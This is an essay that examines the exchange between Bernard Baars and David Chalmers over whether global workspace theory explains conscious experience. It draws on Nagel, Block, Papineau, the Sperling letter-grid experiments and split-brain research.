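# Baars and Chalmers on whether a global workspace can explain conscious experience

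## What were Baars and Chalmers arguing about?

Bernard Baars and David Chalmers were arguing over whether a theory of how information moves around a mind can also explain why anyone experiences it. Baars, a psychologist, developed global workspace theory in the 1980s. Its central idea is that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes that otherwise work separately and unconsciously. In 1995 Chalmers, a philosopher, named the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why the workings of the brain come with experience at all. "Experience" here means what it is like for a subject to be in a state, such as seeing red or having a toothache. Chalmers used Baars's theory as an example of work that leaves the hard problem untouched. Baars answered in 1996, and Chalmers replied in 1997.

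### Baars's theory

Scientists usually learn about a thing by comparing its presence with its absence, but people can't observe their own minds while unconscious. Baars's theory grew out of this problem. In *A cognitive theory of consciousness* (1988), he addressed it by comparing pairs of mental events that are as alike as possible except that one is conscious and the other is not. For example, the memory of this morning's breakfast is unconscious until someone recalls it. People feel a chair when they sit down but soon stop noticing it, although the nervous system still represents the feeling. In the laboratory, the same 30-decibel sound can provide both events in a pair, one before the listener gets used to it and one after. Baars called this method contrastive analysis and treated each pair as a small experiment with consciousness as the variable.

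This method needs a test for which half of the pair is conscious. Baars counted people as conscious of an event if they said so immediately afterwards and an experimenter could check that the report was accurate. In an experiment by George Sperling, viewers saw a three-by-three grid of letters for a fraction of a second. They insisted that they had seen all the letters, but they could name only three or four. When Sperling marked one position at random after the grid had vanished, they could name the letter that had been there, whichever position he marked, so their claim to have seen the whole grid passed the accuracy check. Baars warned against confusing this working definition with experience itself, which also occurs in dreams and other states that nobody can verify. He wanted to explain the experience as well as the report, and wrote that a theory of consciousness is in the first instance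 "a theory of the nature of experience".

The comparisons turned up six differences that recur across perception, memory, language and skill.

| Conscious processes | Unconscious processors |
| --- | --- |
| Slow, prone to error, and apt to interfere with one another | Fast and accurate at their own task |
| Can take almost any content | Each handles a narrow range |
| Can relate any two contents, however arbitrary the link | Work largely in isolation |
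| Consistent at any one moment | Can contradict one another |
| Run one after another | Can run in parallel |
| Have a small capacity | Have a very large capacity taken together |

Some of these are easy to check for yourself. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations, never looks like a mixture of the two. Even professional linguists cannot consciously work out the grammar of a sentence step by step nearly as fast as everyone does it without noticing.

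Baars borrowed a design from artificial intelligence to account for the six differences. Hearsay, a speech-recognition program of the 1970s, consisted of separate specialist programs that posted their hypotheses on a shared "blackboard" where the others could read them. Baars proposed that the nervous system has a similar layout, with a great many unconscious processors, each good at one job, and a global workspace, which is a small shared memory. Processors compete to place a message there. Other processors can support a message by raising its activation or oppose it by lowering it, and a message that loses too much support is replaced by a rival. While a message is in the workspace, every processor receives it, and those that can use it respond. Baars compares this to a hall full of experts, each with a private jargon, who share one blackboard.

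Much of the table follows from the design. There is only one "system as a whole", so a workspace that sends every processor the same message can send only one message at a time. This accounts for the small capacity and the one-after-another order. A message that contradicts itself provokes opposition and does not last, which accounts for the consistency. Skills drop out of consciousness with practice because a single processor eventually learns to do the job without the workspace.

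Baars's example is the children's rhyme "I scream, you scream, we all scream for ice cream". Speech has no physical gaps between most words, so the rhyme reaches the listener as an unbroken string of sound, which Baars spells AYSKREEMYOOSKREEM and so on. If this string occupies the workspace, all the language processors receive it. The vocabulary processor matches the opening sounds to "ah", "I" and "ice". The grammar processor favours "I", because "ice" would be an odd way to start a sentence, and predicts a verb, which "scream" satisfies. It then predicts "at", but the next word is "you", so "I scream" must be a separate clause. Meanwhile, the meaning processor has interpreted the screaming as a sign of fear, and the processor for speakers' intentions has detected that the listener is not screaming and flagged a possible joke. When AYSKREEM recurs after "for", grammar requires a noun, which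 rules out "I" and leaves "ice cream".

The same sounds have been interpreted in two different ways, but the listener is unaware of either decision and consciously hears a sentence with a joke in it. No single processor could have reached that result, and nobody could have known beforehand that knowledge of jokes would be relevant, so there is reason to send the message to every processor. Baars admits that the scene is a little fanciful and that more direct channels between the processors might handle some of the communication.

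Baars also points out a problem with the mechanism. A message needs supporters to gain access to the workspace, but it seems to need a broadcast to find them. Perhaps it gathers support in a series of smaller workspaces, like waiting rooms, on its way up. Or perhaps every candidate message gets global access, but too briefly for anyone to report it. Baars has no evidence to choose between these possibilities and leaves the question open.

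Broadcasting is also only one of five conditions that Baars thought necessary for a conscious event. The message must be internally consistent, and it must be informative, meaning that other processors still have to adapt to it. A self-system, the stable background of goals and expectations against which a person acts, must have access to it. The message may also need to be a perception or an image that lasts a minimum time, typically around a tenth of a second. In his preface to the 2011 edition, Baars complained that many discussions of the theory cover only a fifth of it.

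Researchers have since used the method of matched pairs in brain scanning, and the results favour the broadcasting idea. Baars (2005), in *Global workspace theory of consciousness*, reviews experiments in which Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues flashed a word and immediately followed it with a scrambled image, so that viewers did not consciously see the word. The unseen word activated only the areas of visual cortex that recognise words. When viewers did see the word, it activated those areas more strongly and also produced activity across parietal and prefrontal cortex. By then, researchers had repeated the finding more than a dozen times, with several techniques and in other senses, including hearing and pain. This is good evidence that wide distribution and reportable consciousness occur together. Chalmers did not dispute that, and having the scans ten years earlier would not have changed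 his question.

### Chalmers's question

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers divides the problems of consciousness into easy and hard ones. The easy problems are to explain how a system discriminates and reacts to stimuli, integrates information, reports its own states, focuses attention and controls behaviour deliberately, and how waking differs from sleep. He expects these to take a century or two of difficult work, and calls them easy only because we know what a solution would look like. The hard problem is to explain why experience accompanies any of this.

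His reason for dividing things in this way is an argument about explanation, and it goes in steps.

The easy problems all concern functions. Chalmers uses "function" to mean any causal role in producing behaviour, whether or not anything was designed for that role. Explaining a function means specifying a mechanism that performs it. For example, a scientist who shows how the brain retrieves information about a person's inner states and turns it into speech has mostly explained the person's ability to report those states. Reportability just is the capacity to make such reports, so someone who objected that the scientist had explained how the brain makes reports but not reportability would have misunderstood the word.

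Other sciences work in the same way. A gene is whatever stores hereditary information and passes it on. DNA does this, and showing how it does so explains the gene. Explaining life means explaining how organisms reproduce, adapt, metabolise and so on. Once we have explained these functions, no sensible further question remains in either case.

Chalmers argues that explaining the brain's functions leaves a further question about experience. Suppose we had a complete account of how a brain discriminates, integrates and reports information about a red light. A person could accept all of it and still ask why seeing the light feels like anything, without mistaking the meaning of a word. So a mechanism for the functions, however good, does not by itself explain experience. Chalmers allows that experience may have a function, and that studying some function may one day lead to the missing insight,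 but he holds that we cannot say in advance of any function that explaining it will explain experience.

The natural counterexample is vitalism, the mistaken belief that no physical account could explain living things. Later in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers replies that the vitalists doubted that matter could perform functions such as reproduction, and that this doubt went away when biochemists showed how it could. Nobody in the present argument doubts that the brain can perform its functions. The reply is fair as history, but it shows only that the two cases differ. Chalmers's argument rests on the premise that one can coherently conceive of any physical process going on without experience. A reader who suspects that this only seems coherent because we know so little about the brain will not accept that the further question must remain after every future discovery.

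Chalmers then tests the argument on Baars's theory and on Francis Crick and Christof Koch's proposal that rhythmic firing in the cortex, at 35 to 75 cycles a second, is the basis of consciousness. He grants that the workspace model explains how some information becomes available throughout a system, how the system integrates it, and how people can report it. He calls the model promising as a theory of "awareness", his term for the functional counterpart of experience. But he writes that "an explanation of experience itself is not on offer". Even if the contents of experience are exactly the contents of the workspace, he argues, the best available answer to why we experience them is that they are globally accessible. This leaves open why global accessibility should give rise to experience.

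Baars's book explains well how people can report their conscious experiences. Speech processors belong to the audience for every broadcast, so they receive whatever is conscious and can put it into words. The book does not similarly explain why the broadcast should feel like something. Baars mostly writes that conscious experience is "closely associated with" a workspace, though he once says, as a first approximation, that conscious events simply are those that take place in it. His section on the mind-body problem is a single paragraph of hints about the concept of information. Chalmers's verdict is therefore hard to fault as a reading of the 1988 book.

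Chalmers describes the machinery less accurately. He calls the workspace "a central processor", which suggests something that takes in information and controls what happens to it. Baars had explicitly rejected that picture. In his account, a distributed system has "no central executive", the workspace is just a memory in which different systems can perform operations, and the processors themselves determine which information they take up. He wrote that consciousness "resembles a broadcasting station rather than a government". Baars and Franklin (2003) still described the workspace as a fleeting memory capacity. The error does not weaken Chalmers's argument, which depends only on accessibility, and his next sentence correctly likens the workspace to a communal blackboard. Baars's position would not have been much stronger if Chalmers had listed all five conditions, since one can still ask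 why anybody should experience information that meets them all.

In the same year, the philosopher Ned Block described the same split in different terms. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, distinguished phenomenal consciousness, which is experience, from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning and for rationally guiding speech and action. Block cited Baars among the writers tempted to credit experience with functions that, as far as the evidence shows, the mechanisms of access may perform.

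### The exchange

Chalmers's paper appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 1995. He wrote it as a brisk statement of the issues, mostly for non-philosophers, and three of its paragraphs are about Baars's theory. The paper drew 26 commentaries, from philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, Patricia Churchland and Colin McGinn and from scientists including Crick and Koch, Benjamin Libet and Roger Penrose. Baars's contribution, *Understanding subjectivity* (1996), is seven pages long. Its subtitle is *Global workspace theory and the resurrection of the observing self*, and its abstract is a passage from William James that divides experience into an objective part, whatever we are thinking of, and a subjective part, the inner state in which the thinking happens.

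Chalmers answered all the commentators together in the 44-page *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997). He wrote that everyone had been aware all along of the problem that had made him known, and that his earlier paper had added little more than a catchy name, a small reformulation and one approach to dealing with it. MIT Press published the whole symposium as a book, *Explaining Consciousness: The Hard Problem*.

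## Is the hard problem hard only because its standard is too strict?

Baars argued in *Understanding subjectivity* that the hard problem is hard because of the test philosophers have chosen for subjectivity, and that changing the test can make the problem easy or hard. But Chalmers had not set that test, and relaxing it does not answer his question.

### The empathy criterion

Baars traced the test to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who made the phrase "what it is like" famous in a paper about bats. Bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, a sense unlike any of ours. As Baars read him, Nagel held that to find out whether a bat or another person is conscious, you must know what it is like to be that bat or person. Baars called this the empathy criterion, because it requires one observer to share another's experience. He thought Chalmers had inherited it, since Chalmers had quoted Nagel when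 defining experience.

Baars pointed out that science has never tried to meet the empathy criterion, and doctors do not wait for it. Neurologists who examine someone with a head injury look for the electrical activity of a waking brain and check whether the patient can answer questions, report what they perceive, react to sudden changes, control their speech and movements, use their memory, and say who and where they are. Doctors make life-or-death decisions based on these signs, and Baars thought the signs work very well. Psychologists and brain researchers rely on similar ones. By these practical criteria, someone who looks at a chair and describes it in detail is conscious of the chair, whereas the empathy criterion cannot be applied until some indefinite future in which people can share experiences.

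Baars therefore thought that the criterion did harm, and called it "a rhetorical blocking position". He compared it to a demand he attributed to vitalists around 1900, that biologists use an unspecified vital essence, the *élan vital*, as the standard for what counts as living. If biologists had agreed, he argued, they would have held up the study of the molecular basis of life indefinitely.

Nagel did not propose this criterion, though. In *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), he assumes that bats have experience because they are mammals, and he sees no more reason to doubt it than to doubt that mice or whales do. His argument needs this assumption because he wants to show that we can be sure a bat has experiences whose character we cannot conceive. He also says that he cannot know what experience is like for someone deaf and blind from birth, but can still believe that it is like something.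 In a footnote, he adds that he is not raising the question of whether we can know what it is like to be a bat.

Nagel claimed that to form any conception of a bat's experience, one must take up the bat's point of view, at least roughly. This worried him because physical science progresses by leaving particular points of view behind. He also doubted that anyone could contemplate a physical theory of mind until philosophers had thought harder about the relation between the subjective and the objective. Baars had some reason to read this as a call for delay. But Nagel treated our dependence on empathy as a limitation to overcome. He proposed "an objective phenomenology not dependent on empathy or the imagination", which would describe experiences to beings who cannot have them. For example, one might develop concepts for explaining sight to a person blind from birth. Nagel expected this to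 capture only part of the experience, probably its structure.

### The observing self

Baars wanted to replace the empathy criterion with an older idea, that subjectivity belongs to the self that has the experiences. He quoted Kant's remark that it must be possible for "I think" to accompany all of a person's representations, which would otherwise be nothing to that person. He also quoted William James, who called the subjective part of experience the inner state in which thinking happens. Baars identified that state with the self. Neither philosopher thought the self was impossible to understand. Baars therefore replaced Chalmers's division between easy and hard problems with a distinction between the contents of consciousness, such as the chair, and the observing self that has access to them.

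Baars described the self as a framework of intentions and expectations that has been stable for so long that we stop noticing it until it breaks, as when someone who has lost a close friend says that a part of them has gone. He argued that the self and the contents of consciousness can vary independently, like the size and shape of an object. A person can go shopping and then read a book, and have quite different experiences with much the same sense of self. A child absorbed in a fairy tale identifies with the characters, and years later can read the same story without doing so. Baars offered this as a case where the contents stay the same and the self changes. The example is weak because only the text stays the same. An adult rereading the story probably experiences it differently in many ways.

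Split-brain patients provide more substantial evidence. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* describes the typical experiment. The experimenter briefly shows a picture in the patient's left visual field, so it reaches the right hemisphere. The patient reports seeing nothing. When asked to point to something related, they choose correctly with the left hand but cannot correctly explain why it is related. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga concluded from experiments like this that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which gives a running commentary on the person's experience.

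Baars took the interpreter to be one of several observing selves, and thought there was good evidence for others that deal with movement, emotion and social life. He pointed out that researchers had learned about the interpreter by questioning patients, without knowing what it is like to be one.

But these patients also raise a problem for the practical criteria. Baars later wrote that the right hemisphere very likely has its own executive system, which can follow spoken requests, control the hand and match pictures on instruction. Something in the patient therefore seems to be conscious of the picture if the test is voluntary control, but nothing does if the test is verbal report. Researchers still disagree about which answer is right. Roger Sperry, a pioneer of the field, argued that the two hemispheres have separate conscious experiences, but according to *Hemispheric disparity theory*,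 patients report largely unified experience. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* adds that patients with a disobedient hand do not report a second personality inside them, and that recent studies have questioned the textbook findings. The evidence also comes from relatively few patients, and *Split-Brain* explains that they did not all have the same operation.

Many philosophers had thought that an observing self was impossible. Gilbert Ryle argued that if we explain consciousness by an inner observer who watches its contents, we then have to explain the observer. If that takes another observer inside the first, the explanation never ends. In *Understanding subjectivity*, Baars answered with Daniel Dennett's point that the regress arises only if the inner observer has all the abilities it is supposed to explain. A team of simpler systems, none of which can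 do what the whole person does, would avoid it. Baars suggested that we think of observers as pattern recognisers, since many brain systems respond to patterns in the output of others. He also pointed to the maps of the body in the sensorimotor cortex, which neuroscientists call homunculi, or little humans, and wrote that the brain's anatomy looks like a physical refutation of Ryle. These maps do not refute Ryle, because a map of the body does not observe anything, but the argument about simpler systems does stop the regress.

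That argument raises a difficulty for Baars, because recognising a pattern is a function, and Chalmers counts explaining functions as an easy problem. We can ask why the work of a team of pattern recognisers comes with experience, just as we can ask why a broadcast from a global workspace does. Baars could avoid the question by supposing the inner observer has experience from the start, but then he would be explaining experience by something that already has it, which was Ryle's complaint.

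### Does anything observe experience?

In *Brain, conscious experience and the observing self*, Baars, Ramsoy and Laureys (2003) looked for the observing self in the brain. They asked what the frontal and parietal areas that become active in conscious perception contribute, since these areas are not needed to identify what a person sees. Parietal cortex contains unconscious maps of space, some of them centred on the body. People with damage to the right parietal cortex may lose the left half of their visual world and eat only from the right half of a plate. Some can still see their left leg but believe it belongs to someone else and try to throw it out of bed. Parts of prefrontal cortex interpret conscious events and use them to control action. The three researchers treated all of these as functions of the subject of experience, as opposed to its objects.

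Baars and colleagues then compared four unconscious states with very different causes: deep sleep, coma and vegetative states, epileptic loss of consciousness, and general anaesthesia. In all four, metabolism falls markedly in frontal and parietal areas. They suggested that an unconscious person may have lost more than the contents of consciousness, and that "the observing subject might not be at home".

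They offered this as a hypothesis and acknowledged that these areas have many other functions. Their comparison also allows another explanation. In all four states, slow synchronised waves replace the fast, flexible activity of the waking brain, and its regions largely stop communicating. Losing that communication might be enough to end consciousness, whether or not it also disables a self.

Thomas Clark, of the Center for Naturalism, objected to the idea of an inner observer. In *Is there an observing self?* (Clark, 2004), he argued that the whole person observes, and that when one part of the brain passes information to another, neither part observes anything. In his account, the brain represents the world with the person in it, and this representation includes a feeling of being a subject. He thought Baars had mistaken that feeling for an actual witness. Clark added that the feeling is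 absent in certain mystical experiences and pathological conditions, so consciousness may not require it. He concluded that experience itself is "unwitnessed and unobserved".

Baars (2004), in *The evidence is overwhelming for an observing self in the brain*, replied that the question is empirical and that Clark had offered no evidence. The left-hemisphere interpreter takes in conscious information from the right side of the visual field, interprets it and makes voluntary decisions, so Baars thought it was accurate to call it an observing self. He also argued that psychiatrists must rely on some conception of an observing executive when they classify conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder as alien to the self. People with that disorder lose executive control over ordinary actions such as checking a lock.

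Baars was unfair to say that Clark had no evidence, since cases in which people are conscious without feeling like a subject count against the claim that consciousness requires that feeling. For the most part, though, Baars and Clark accepted the same brain systems and disagreed about whether to call what those systems do "observing". The choice of word doesn't help with the hard problem. In Baars's description, the information is already conscious when the interpreter receives it, so the interpreter cannot explain why it is conscious.

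### Three questions about a bat

In reply to the charge about empathy, Chalmers said he thought Baars had slightly misinterpreted the problem. To solve it, scientists have to explain why bats and humans have any experience in the first place, which he considered a perfectly reasonable scientific question. They do not have to undergo a bat's experiences, although he remarked that this would be nice.

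We can ask three separate questions about a bat: whether it is conscious, what its experience is like, and why it has any experience.

Baars's practical criteria are a way of finding out who is conscious, and they work well for adults who can talk. They would need adapting for a bat, which would fail much of the neurologist's examination because it cannot answer questions or say where it is. But Baars was right that we can often tell whether someone is conscious without sharing their experience, and Nagel and Chalmers never denied this.

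Empathy matters when we want to know what a bat's experience is like. If Nagel is right, we can currently form an idea of it only by taking up the bat's point of view.

Chalmers was asking why the bat has experience, which empathy would not explain. If you could feel exactly what a bat feels when its sonar picks up a moth, you would know what the experience is like, but you still would not know why activity in the bat's brain feels like anything. The same is true of our own experience. I know what my toothache is like without empathy, but that knowledge does not explain why the events in my nerves and brain hurt. So a scientist could fully meet the empathy criterion without solving the hard problem, and dropping the criterion does not make the problem easier.

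The charge that Chalmers blocks research also fails, because he thought it entirely reasonable for Baars to take the existence of experience for granted and investigate which mental processes it goes with.

### Vitalism and evidence

Chalmers did discuss vitalism in his 1997 reply, but he was answering Dennett. Dennett had imagined a vitalist who worries about a hard problem of life, and claimed that if Chalmers's argument about consciousness worked, a similar argument would prove vitalism true. Chalmers repeated his earlier point that real vitalists doubted only whether matter could perform the functions of life, and thought it no accident that Dennett had to invent one who asked for more. More generally, he argued that we observe only the structure and function of things in the outside world, so we have no reason to think that anything else about them needs explaining, whereas with consciousness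 alone we have access to something more. Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, argued instead that the analogy with vitalism has merit.

Baars used the analogy to compare standards for deciding what is alive or conscious, whereas Dennett used it to compare what remains to be explained. Part of Chalmers's answer still applies. Vitalists proposed a vital force to explain things they could observe, such as reproduction, so biologists could give up the force and keep everything it was meant to explain. Nobody proposed experience to explain something else, and a psychologist who gave it up would lose part of what a theory of consciousness is about.

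Baars later turned from the criterion to the question itself. In *The mind-body problem is scientifically untestable and irrelevant* (2003), he wrote that philosophers had debated mind and body for 26 centuries without getting any closer to a solution, which he took as a sign that they were probably asking the wrong question. He allowed that they might instead be facing a genuine paradox, like Zeno's, which he said was resolved in the late 19th century with the mathematics of infinite series. In either case, he advised scientists to look for testable questions. But Zeno's paradox is an awkward example for someone who wants to replace armchair reasoning with evidence, because by Baars's own account mathematics resolved it without experiment.

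Baars took a harder line in an interview about his 2019 book, Scientific American's *On Consciousness*. With apologies to "my friend David Chalmers", he said the hard problem has no supporting evidence and is not testable. He compared it to the cosmic ether, which physicists dropped around 1900, and the life force, which biologists abandoned. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that an empirical hypothesis is useless unless evidence could show it is false. He said he makes a rule of ignoring untestable ideas.

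Chalmers regards experience as a datum, something we already know about and want to explain, whereas the ether and the life force were hypotheses. He had made this point in 1997, when Dennett asked for independent evidence to justify "postulating" experience. Chalmers replied that nobody postulates it. He asked what independent evidence leads physicists to introduce space and time, since all the relevant evidence is already about things in space and time. Similarly, he wrote, the evidence for experience is itself experiential.

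Popper's rule applies to answers, not to questions. "Why is there experience?" makes no prediction, but neither does "Why do the planets move as they do?", and astronomers could still test their answers to that. Baars has a stronger case against the answers to the hard problem. Chalmers accepts that no experiment open to other observers could conclusively decide between theories of how experience depends on the brain. He also relies on argument rather than experiment for his claim that explaining functions leaves experience unexplained, and he admits that his arguments start by assuming that experience is distinct from any function.

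Dennett rejects that starting point. Clark, in *Killing the Observer*, questions Chalmers's idea of special access. He argues that we do not observe private facts about our experience, although it strongly seems to us that we do.

It is harder for Baars to answer this way, because he too treats experience as a datum. In the 2003 paper on the observing self, Baars and colleagues considered replacing "conscious" with "accurately reportable", but decided against it because that would miss an essential fact, that the reports are about experiences. If they are right, every experiment in which a volunteer accurately reports seeing a word is evidence that the experience Chalmers asks about exists.

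## Do the links between processing and experience close the gap?

Baars's second argument in *Understanding subjectivity* is that experience and information processing change together all the time, which would be odd if they were as separate as the split between hard and easy problems suggests. This argument does not depend on empathy.

### A letter and three numbers

Baars's first example is the letter "p". Telling it from "q", "b" and "d" is discrimination, which Chalmers counts among the easy problems, and we can easily imagine a robot doing it without experiencing anything. But when distraction, boredom, fatigue or an overloaded memory makes people less clearly conscious of the "p", their ability to tell it from other letters drops steeply. Baars concluded that consciousness appears to be necessary for discrimination, at least in creatures we believe to be conscious.

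You can try the second example yourself by keeping the numbers 92, 14 and 6 in mind while you read the next few sentences. According to Baars, you will lose the meaning of what you read. In his theory, this happens because the numbers and the sentence compete for a workspace too small to hold both. You also experience this loss. Baars took this to mean that experience and processing act on each other, and he asked how they could if the hard problem were so different from the easy ones. He concluded that the easy and hard parts of the mind are "two different aspects of the same thing". He wrote that nature does not usually make two mirror-image phenomena, one to do the work and the other for a private show.

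The first example proves less than Baars wanted. Fatigue might weaken both the awareness of the letter and the ability to identify it, without either depending on the other. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, can often discriminate between things they say they cannot see. Baars's own theory also requires unconscious discrimination, since its language processors distinguish "I" from "ice" before the listener is aware of any choice. His two conclusions are also hard to combine, because if experience and processing are one thing, it is unclear how they could interact.

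Baars believed that processing and experience are tightly linked. Chalmers replied that he believed in the link too, and had pointed out some of the connections himself. He wrote that the difference between the easy and hard problems is conceptual and does not imply that the two are unrelated. Hearts and kidneys are also linked, since animals with kidneys generally have hearts and the kidneys soon fail if the heart stops, but explaining how the heart pumps blood does not explain how the kidneys filter it.

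In his 1995 paper, Chalmers had even proposed a principle describing the link, which he called structural coherence. It holds that whatever a person experiences corresponds to information directly available for controlling behaviour in general, and usually for report. Conversely, when information is available in this way, the person has a corresponding experience. The match extends to details. For example, the colours we see vary in hue, saturation and intensity, and the visual system analyses light along three axes. A more intense emotion also has a greater effect on later processing.

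This gives Chalmers a use for Baars's theory. If experience accompanies global availability, then whatever makes information globally available is a correlate of experience, and he listed the workspace among the candidates. He thought that studying the information available to a bat might even tell us something, indirectly, about what its experience is like. But he denied that the principle follows from the facts about processing. We can imagine someone who sees red where others see green, with all the relations between colours unchanged, and we can imagine the same processing with no experience at all.

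Chalmers would therefore expect both of Baars's results. Anything that stops the "p" from becoming globally available should dim the experience and impair the discrimination. This would happen if experience were the same thing as broadcasting, if broadcasting caused it, or if a law of nature made the two go together. We cannot use examples of the two changing together to decide which of these is true.

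Chalmers also had a two-aspect theory. He suggested that information has a physical aspect and an experienced one, but by 1997 he thought the theory was more likely to be wrong than right.

Baars's remark about a private show is more of a challenge. If physical causes fully account for what people do, and experience is something extra, then experience seems to do nothing. Chalmers found no fatal flaw in this view, but he thought it inelegant and wanted to avoid it. He was more attracted to Bertrand Russell's idea that physics describes how particles affect one another but leaves out what they are in themselves. Perhaps they are experience, or some simpler ingredient of it. Experience would then be part of what causes people's actions. Chalmers admitted that it is not at all obvious how these ingredients could add up to one person's experience.

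### The brute fact

According to Chalmers, Baars suggested in conversation that we should just accept the link as a brute fact, and remarked that psychologists are used to dealing in brute facts. On this view, people experience what is in their global workspace, and there is no more to explain. Baars does not say this in his 1996 paper, so we have only Chalmers's account of it.

Chalmers thought the suggestion had some merit, but that a theory with this brute fact in it has two parts: the facts about processing, and a bridging principle that connects them to experience. The principle does not follow from the facts, so the theory has to add it. Calling experience and processing two aspects of one thing does not remove this need, because the theory still has to explain what ties the aspects together and why there are two.

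Chalmers was willing to accept some brute facts. He proposed to treat experience as fundamental, as physicists treat mass and space-time, and to look for basic laws that connect it with physical processes. Newton explained why apples fall without explaining why gravity exists, and Chalmers hoped for a theory of consciousness as good as Newton's theory of gravity.

The philosopher Eugene Mills objected that such laws would give us only a sophisticated set of correlations and leave the hard problem unsolved. Chalmers replied that if a solution must explain consciousness in purely physical terms, we should call the hard problem the "impossible problem". This reply weakens his complaint that Baars's workspace theory leaves open why global accessibility gives rise to experience, because his own theory would also end in laws that nobody can explain.

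The remaining disagreement is about where an explanation may stop. Chalmers wanted the unexplained part to be as simple as possible, and he thought a fundamental law about complex organisation would be as odd as one about telephones. A global workspace, in which many processors compete to broadcast, is a complex organisation. Since nobody will solve the whole problem at once, Baars could stop for now at the link between workspace and experience, but Chalmers expected a simpler law to explain that link eventually.

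### Could experience simply be the broadcast?

We don't need a law of nature to connect lightning with electrical discharge, because they are the same thing. Perhaps experience and global broadcasting are also the same thing, in which case we can accept the link between them without adding a law. Two other commentators on Chalmers's paper, Clark and Valerie Hardcastle, defended an identity of this kind. They argued that once scientists find a physical process that always goes with experience, the best hypothesis is that the two are identical.

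Chalmers objected that scientists normally have to earn an identity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* sets out how they earned the one between genes and DNA:

1. A gene is the unit of hereditary transmission. (This is what the word means.)
2. Regions of DNA are the unit of hereditary transmission. (Biologists discovered this.)
3. Therefore, genes are regions of DNA.

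Anyone who understands the word "gene" and knows what DNA does can work out that genes are DNA. To work out in the same way that experience is a physical process, we would need to define experience by what it does. Dennett would accept such a definition, but Clark and Hardcastle agreed with Chalmers that the concept of experience is distinct from the concept of any function. They therefore cannot derive the identity between experience and a physical process from the physical facts, and have to add it as an axiom.

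Chalmers argued that the only other unexplained connections of this sort in nature are fundamental laws. He accused the identity theorists of wanting a law's explanatory power without admitting that they had added anything to the world. He wrote that their theory would have the same structure as his own, and that if someone insisted on calling the added principle an identity, he would eventually stop arguing.

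Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, gives the strongest materialist answer. He argues that identities need no explanation because they could not have been otherwise. You might ask why Mark Twain had two names, but it would make no sense to ask why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens. Similarly, if experience is broadcasting, it makes no sense to ask why broadcasting comes with experience.

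Chalmers had already answered an earlier version of this argument. Even if we cannot explain why Twain was Clemens, he wrote, someone who had the relevant concepts and knew all the physical facts could derive that he was. Papineau doubts this. He thinks nobody could derive "Saul Kripke is the greatest living philosopher" from physics and the meanings of the words, because a name does not describe its bearer. Nobody could derive "Today is Tuesday" that way either. Yet neither statement seems mysterious, so our inability to derive facts about consciousness from physics cannot be what makes consciousness seem mysterious.

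Papineau also asks what a derivation would add. Water expands when it freezes, and so does H2O. This is good evidence that water is H2O, whether or not expanding is part of what "water" means. We could get the same kind of evidence that pain is a brain process by finding one with the same causes and effects as pain.

In his view, the mystery arises because we don't believe that experiences are brain processes. Someone who says that pain is a brain process, and then asks why that process feels like anything, is still picturing pain as something extra that the brain produces.

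I think Papineau is right that once we accept an identity, it makes no sense to ask why it holds. But we need a reason to accept it, and a correlation between broadcasting and experience isn't enough, because it would fit Chalmers's laws just as well. Papineau's main reason is that if every physical event has a physical cause, and pain makes people pull their hands away from a fire, then pain must be physical. The alternatives are to deny that pain moves the hand, to deny that every physical event has a physical cause, or to adopt something like Russell's picture. Someone who finds all three less believable than an identity has good reason to accept the identity, even without a derivation.

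Identifying experience with broadcasting would be risky for Baars, because a single case of one without the other would refute the claim, whereas a correlation can hold despite a few exceptions.

### Twelve letters

Block, who had distinguished experience from access, thinks people experience more than they can access. His *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007) returns to Sperling's experiment, this time with twelve letters in three rows of four. As before, viewers could name only three or four of the letters they said they had seen. But when a tone sounded after the grid had vanished, telling them which row to report, they could name three or four letters from that row, whichever it was. They could not have known in advance which row to remember, so they must briefly have kept information about at least nine of the twelve letters. The results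 were the same whether the grid appeared for 15 milliseconds or 500.

In a later experiment, Landman and colleagues showed people eight rectangles for half a second, then a blank screen, then eight rectangles again. A line pointed to one rectangle, and the viewer had to say whether it had turned. People could keep track of about four rectangles when the line appeared with the second set, but six or seven when it appeared during the blank, even 1.5 seconds after the first set had gone. Sligte and colleagues tried the same thing with up to 32 items. People retained about 16 when the pointer appeared late in the blank, but only a little over four once the second set had appeared.

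Block takes the global workspace to be working memory, which holds about four items. He believes the viewers who say they saw everything, and concludes that they experienced many more items than the workspace could hold. If so, the brain's machinery for experience is at least partly different from its machinery for access. He no longer argues, as he did in the 1990s, that Sperling's viewers had experiences they could not access. They could access any letter if the cue came in time, but not all the letters at once.

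The argument depends on whether the viewers were right about their experience. Block considers the possibility that they were mistaken, like someone who thinks a refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever they look. According to *Reportability and illusions of phenomenality* (2008), a commentary that defends a workspace model, many experiments suggest that the rich experience we supposedly have but cannot report is largely an illusion.

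The links between processing and experience are hard to check, because researchers learn about experience mainly from reports. Block describes a patient, G.K., whose brain injury stops him from reporting an object on his left when there is another on his right. When he says he sees no face on the left, a brain area that responds to faces is almost as active as when he does report one. He may be experiencing a face that he cannot access, or the activity may not be enough for experience. He would say he sees no face in either case, so researchers cannot tell from his report which is true.

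In *Global Workspace Theory Emerges Unscathed*, Shanahan and Baars accept what Sperling's viewers say but deny that it harms the theory. They argue that Block has confused the workspace with working memory. In their account, the brain broadcasts the whole grid when it appears, for one or more cycles of about a tenth of a second, and the viewer experiences all of it. The broadcast leaves unconscious traces in short-term memory. The tone then prompts the brain to retrieve one row and broadcast it again so that the viewer can report it. By then, the other traces have faded. The viewer has therefore experienced more than they can report, but the brain broadcast everything they experienced.

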